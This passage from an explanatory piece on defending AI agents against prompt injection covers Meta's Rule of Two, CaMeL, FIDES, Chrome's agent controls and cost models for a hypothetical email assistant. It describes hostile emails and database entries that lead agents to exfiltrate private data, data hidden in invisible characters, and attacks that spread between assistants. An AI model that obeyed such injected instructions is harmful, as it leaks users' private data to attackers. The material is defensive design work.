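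Ordinary access control is not enough to limit what an attack can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The email assistant uses its user's own account, so the mail server cannot distinguish a message the user requested from one prompted by a stranger's hidden text. Other software has to track where each request came from.

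### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick check. Until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs to read untrusted content such as web pages, access private data such as internal files, and communicate externally requires a person's approval or another reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context window, so the earlier text is no longer part of the model's input. Within a session, an agent may browse the web first and open internal files later, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally when it opens them.

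In Meta's main example, a spam message tells an email bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The bot's developers can prevent this by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check any message to an untrusted recipient. The invented email assistant, as originally planned, has all three properties, so it breaks the rule.

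The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. If the assistant reads strangers' mail and can send messages, an attacker can use it for phishing in the user's name, even if the assistant has no access to private files. Mail from trusted senders is not always safe, because criminals take over accounts and friends forward other people's messages. If the agent saves notes between sessions, a hostile instruction can enter in one session and take effect in the next.

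Meta acknowledges other gaps. The rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and it works poorly for agents that run in the background, where nobody is available to approve their actions. Users may also confirm a warning without reading it.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, introduces CaMeL, a design for agents that need all three properties. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two models, only one of which has tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the plumber's latest invoice and send it to her accountant.

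1. The planning model reads her request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program: search the mail, pick out the invoice, send it to the accountant. It never sees an email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails in variables, which the planning model's program can refer to only by name.
3. When a step requires understanding text, such as deciding which attachment is the invoice, the program passes the text to a second model. That model has no tools, so a hostile email can make it give a wrong answer but cannot make it send anything.
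4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and attaches the same record to anything derived from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security rules. One rule might forbid sending a private document to anyone who is not entitled to read it.

If the plumber's email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's tax papers to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the email cannot add one. The hidden text could still make the second model pick the wrong attachment, and the program would then send that attachment to the accountant. If the program had to look up the accountant's address in an email, an attacker could supply his own address, and only the rules in the last step would stop the invoice from reaching him.

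Untrusted text can also affect which branch of a program runs. If the user asks the assistant to accept an invitation when the venue is nearby and decline it otherwise, the sender can get it accepted by lying about the venue. CaMeL limits the attacker to the choices already in the program.

The interpreter may itself be a weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the interpreter's restricted version of Python keeps some awkward features of the full language, such as errors that change which code runs next, and recommends a language designed for security.

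### CaMeL's results and costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, Slack, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent's tools return. In the revised version of their paper, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. "Provable" means that the protection follows from the interpreter's rules, whether or not the model resists an attack, and is limited to what those rules cover.

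CaMeL also stopped most attacks in later tests, but most of them found that it reduced task completion by more than earlier tests had shown. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. The adaptive attacker did much better against filters. PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28% of the adapted ones.

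Two other defences that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points in the same comparison. They may offer a better trade-off than CaMeL for many products, though some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed ROPE.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a much worse trade-off. CaMeL reduced the success rate of newly generated attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. A filter called PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 90%. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had only about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in task completion is too large to be explained that way.

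Part of the disagreement about how much CaMeL reduces task completion may come from how testers set it up. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the standard tool descriptions omit the format, and they added it. Even so, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed on a benchmark of professional work by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss should continue to shrink.

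Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original CaMeL, found a more serious problem when several agents work together. They built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages and a third coordinates them, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A hostile entry in the database contained an instruction to send the same information to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request and sent the applicants' details to both places.

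They solved this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and never with the separate channels. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence for the design than the explanation of why the attack fails. They also left CaMeL's data-flow rules off, to test only whether an attacker could change the plan.

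CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, because it has to write a program, run it in the interpreter, rewrite it after errors and call the second model to read untrusted text.

### Six design patterns

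A company can use parts of this approach without adopting all of CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which developers can combine.

| Pattern | What it prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Hostile text in the results cannot reach the model | Any action the developers did not write in advance |
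| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Hostile text cannot add or replace an action | Changing the plan in response to what it finds; an attacker can still alter the contents of a message |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One hostile document cannot affect how the agent treats the others | Tasks that do not divide neatly by document; a document can still misrepresent itself |
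| Dual LLM: one model has tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Hostile text cannot reach the model that has the tools | Acting on new instructions in the text; an attacker can still corrupt a summary or draft |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a program that calls tools and other models, as in CaMeL | Hostile text cannot add steps to the program | Tasks whose steps nobody can specify beforehand; an attacker can still alter content |
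| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Hostile text in the prompt cannot shape the answer | Details of the request that the answer might need |

For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend planning first or using two models. They think that which actions such an assistant takes, and in what order, should very rarely depend on untrusted mail, so fixing them in advance would lose little. They also describe an attack that gets past both designs. The user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, and hidden text in that email makes the assistant hide private information in the reply as invisible characters. Sending a reply was part of the plan, and the user would see nothing wrong with the draft.

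The patterns work less well when a user leaves the agent to decide what to do, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", because the agent cannot plan its actions before reading the list that determines them. Ma and colleagues separated such requests from those that specify the action, such as changing an address. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the decision was delegated and 43.3% when the action was fully specified.

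### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent learn a little from untrusted data. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether it is trustworthy and who may read it, and stores untrusted data in variables, as CaMeL does. Before each action, it checks a policy and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the decision or if the information would reach someone who may not read it.

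Suppose a user asks FIDES to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The planning model's next step depends on what the emails contain, so a separate model without tools reads them and may return only "yes" or "no". That answer is safe to pass to the planning model because neither word can contain a hidden instruction. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date and names into a variable, whose contents go directly into the calendar. A sender can still cause a false calendar entry but cannot trigger a bank transfer.

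On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks. Without the checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES. The basic agent also stopped every attack once it had the checks, so the advantage of FIDES was that it completed more tasks with the checks on in three of the four settings.

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, without attacks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
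|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES did about 8 percentage points better than the basic agent when both ran under the same checks. The unprotected agent averaged 84% across the four settings, while FIDES averaged 50%. This second comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to add FIDES to a working product. Using a stronger model, o1, recovered some of the loss, raising FIDES from 41% to 68% in the travel setting.

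The loss also depends on the type of task. Costa and colleagues classified only 5% of the office tasks as requiring the planning model to react to what it read, compared with more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. This supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' claim that an email assistant can usually plan ahead.

The perfect security result is easier to achieve in a test than in a product. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That gave them a clear baseline, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also warn that the extra model calls add delay, which they had not tried to reduce.

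### Google's agent controls in Chrome

Google has built some of these ideas into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly. If the critic rejects an action, the agent has to plan again or return control to the user.

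Chrome's design also restricts which websites the agent can use for a task. The agent can only read some sites, but can read and act on others. A component isolated from web content decides whether a new site is relevant to the task, so an agent buying a shirt should be unable to open the user's webmail. The first version tracked only the sites on which the agent could act. That may help explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing early in 2026, still found the conditions for cross-site theft in Chrome.

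Users have to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Chrome identifies the sensitive sites by checking a list, so a hidden instruction cannot change the result. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" first, so this protection may depend partly on a model recognising the action.

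Parker says Google will adjust the controls to reduce unnecessary friction, but gives no figures for completed tasks, added delay or confirmations. The post shows that a company can build these limits into a mass-market product, but not how much less useful they make it.

### Redesigning the email assistant

The invented email company could copy CaMeL's design, but the extra computing might cost more than it saved. If the assistant's computing costs $100,000 a month and that cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens, CaMeL would add about $180,000 a month. Ordinary hijacks cost an expected $200,000 a month at the original rate of 1.0%, but only $40,000 once patches reduce the rate to 0.2%.

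The company chooses a simpler change. Ordinary software between the model and the mail server holds every message to an address the user has never written to, and sends it only if the user confirms. An address counts as known only if the user has typed it or confirmed it before, because an attacker could otherwise have the assistant add his address to the user's contacts first. The software also has to cover calendar invitations, automatic forwarding and shared links, because each can send a file to a stranger.

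Suppose this reduces the average loss per hijack from $20,000 to $1,000, because a hijacked assistant can usually no longer send files to the attacker. With 1,000 hostile messages a month, the two versions compare as follows:

- Patched: 2 hijacks × $20,000 = $40,000 a month
- Redesigned, without the patches: 10 hijacks × $1,000 = $10,000 a month

Attackers succeed five times as often against the redesigned assistant but cause only a quarter of the losses. This result depends on the company's guess that each hijack of the redesigned assistant costs $1,000. At $4,000, the advantage would disappear. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that messages to known addresses can do real damage, for example by asking a colleague to approve a risky request or ignore a security alert.

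The redesigned assistant could also still fail the company's test. Under the acceptance criteria, a message that the software holds doesn't count as a hijack, because the attacker didn't get what he wanted. But a false message to a colleague and a spoiled summary both count, so the measured rate might remain above 0.5%. If the company wants to release the assistant because hijacks do less harm, it has to change the criterion to set separate limits for hijacks that send something out and those that don't.

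### Users who approve everything

The calculation assumes that users refuse the attacker's messages. Let q be the share of hijacks in which the user approves one, and suppose that each approval restores the full loss of $20,000. The redesigned assistant then costs:

10 × [$20,000q + $1,000(1 − q)] = $10,000 + $190,000q

This reaches $40,000 when q is about 16%. The company would have done better to patch the old assistant if users approve more than that, and the redesign achieves nothing if they approve everything.

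| Monthly loss if users approve this share of hostile requests | None | 10% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched only | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Redesigned only | $10,000 | $29,000 | $105,000 | $200,000 |
| Patched and redesigned | $2,000 | $5,800 | $21,000 | $40,000 |

The company should therefore keep the patches. With both, careless users can at worst bring the loss back to that of the patched assistant.

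Confirmations also take time, though far less than approving every message would. If one message in 20 goes to a new address, the 50,000 users together spend about 700 hours a month on confirmations, worth about $21,000 on the earlier assumptions. With that cost included, patching and redesigning together is still better than patching alone if users approve fewer than about 45% of hostile requests.

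The company can measure q with harmless imitation attacks, for instance in a pilot. If 10 out of 100 are approved, the 95% interval for q is about 5% to 18%, easily low enough to justify combining the redesign with the patches. This result doesn't establish whether the redesign would be better on its own.

Design can reduce careless approvals. The software should take the new address and the names of any attached files directly from the message and show them in the approval request. The request should not include the model's explanation of why the message is necessary, because a hijacked model could write a convincing one. The software can also strip invisible characters, which even a careful user would miss. Reviewing a message is harder through a voice interface, so the company might require confirmation on a screen.

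### Stopping an outbreak

The new-address rule does little against an outbreak, because the user has already written to the contacts who would receive the hostile message. Whether the attack spreads depends on R, the average number of further hijacks that each one causes:

R = n × s × p

Here n is the number of messages a hijacked assistant sends, s is the share of recipients who use the same assistant, and p is the chance that the message hijacks such a recipient's assistant. If a hijacked assistant messages 200 contacts, 5% of them use the same assistant, and the message works half the time, R is 5. The number of new hijacks then grows about fivefold at each step until the attack runs out of new inboxes.

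If the software allows only one unconfirmed message in response to each incoming email, R falls to 0.025 and the attack soon dies out. Even in a firm where everybody uses the assistant, R would be 0.5, so each original hijack would lead to an average of one more in total. This limit would rarely bother anyone, because few ordinary emails call for several messages. It could prevent far more expected loss than the new-address rule, since an outbreak accounted for $500,000 of the expected monthly loss.

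### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall, a feature of new Windows computers, in May 2024, then withdrew it and changed its architecture before launch. Recall saved a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users could search for anything they had seen. Security researchers found that malicious software running under the user's account could read the database that held the text from these pictures. An attacker who got into the computer would find months of messages and bank pages already collected and searchable.

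Microsoft first said it would leave Recall off unless the user turned it on. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, it withdrew the feature from general release. David Weston, who led Windows security, described the new design that September in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Recall encrypted the pictures, processed them in a protected area separate from the rest of Windows, and required users to prove they were present, for example with their face or fingerprint, before searching. Users could also remove the feature. General release began in April 2025, about ten months late.

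Microsoft redesigned the system on the assumption that malicious software will sometimes get onto the computer, and the collection is now much harder to steal. An attacker can still wait until the user unlocks the data and steal it then, so Microsoft added time limits and restrictions on repeated attempts.

Recall's problem was not prompt injection, and Microsoft could rebuild the product without supporting an old version because nobody depended on it yet. The email company may not have that advantage. Microsoft announced Recall with much the same weakness that it later spent months correcting, so the redesign would probably have taken less work before the announcement.

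### Android's move to memory-safe languages

Android shows what a gradual redesign can achieve. Many serious software flaws let an attacker read or write parts of a computer's memory that a program should not touch. C and C++ leave programmers to prevent these flaws, while newer, memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically. Google began writing more of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old code in place.

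In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google report that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that the share has fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the smaller share isn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common. Google made other security improvements in those years, so memory-safe languages may not account for the whole decline.

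Changing how people wrote new code reduced the number of flaws even though the old code remained, because most flaws are in new code. Programmers find and fix the flaws in old code over time, and Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

The email company can copy only part of Google's approach. It should build every new function on the safer design. But its old functions will not become safer with age the way Google's old code did, because attackers can keep rewording their messages, so it has to move the dangerous old functions to the safer design too. The new-address rule is also weaker than a memory-safe language, because it limits the damage from a hijack but does not prevent one.

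### Migrating while the old system runs

Suppose the company has already released the patched assistant and needs six months to move everything to the new design. It should start with the function that causes the most loss. If sending files accounts for $16,000 of the $20,000 lost in an average hijack, two hijacks a month cost $32,000 through that function. Moving it in the first month instead of the last could save up to $160,000.

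The software that holds messages to new addresses works the same way whichever model wrote the message, so the company can add it to both versions at the same time. Users of the old version then get the most important protection before the rest of the new design is ready. The engineers keep patching the old version until its last user has moved to the new one.

Before the new version acts for anyone, the company can run it alongside the old one for users who agree. The new version proposes actions without carrying them out, and engineers compare the proposals with what the users wanted. This reveals tasks that the new design cannot complete, which ordinary security tests would miss. Running both versions roughly doubles the computing, so the company would do it for a sample of users.

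A half-finished migration creates risks. The new part of the system may keep untrusted text separate but then pass it to an old part that treats everything it receives as an instruction. The protected agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test leaked the applicants' details this way. Engineers therefore have to check every connection between the two versions. They should also withdraw the old version's access to each account as its user moves to the new one, so that an attacker can't keep using the weaker version after everyone believes it has gone.

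If the new version fails, returning to the old one would restore the permissions the company wanted to remove. Falling back to the new version with fewer functions, such as drafting only, is safer. The old version also needs a shutdown date, and the executive should sign off on any customer who keeps it longer. Large customers with unusual requirements will ask for exceptions, and they may have the most valuable files.

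### When to withdraw a function

Some functions stop being useful under a safer design. Suppose the assistant answers urgent mail while the user is asleep. It has to read strangers' messages, search private files and reply without approval, so it needs all three properties in Meta's rule. Requiring confirmation would make it safe, but the replies would wait until the user woke up. If the function earns $15,000 a month and leads to one hijack a month that costs $20,000, the company should withdraw it.

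The company should also withdraw a function if users cannot judge what they are approving. A user can recognise an unfamiliar address, but few people can tell whether a change to their mail server's settings is safe. If tests show that users approve hostile requests nearly as often as genuine ones, the confirmation step provides little protection.

Withdrawal can be temporary. If the company knows how to make file search safe but needs three months to do it, it can switch the function off until then and tell customers what has to happen before it returns. It should first ask customers what they use the function for. If most of them only want to find old invoices, a conventional search box that the user operates would be enough, and no model would have to read the files.
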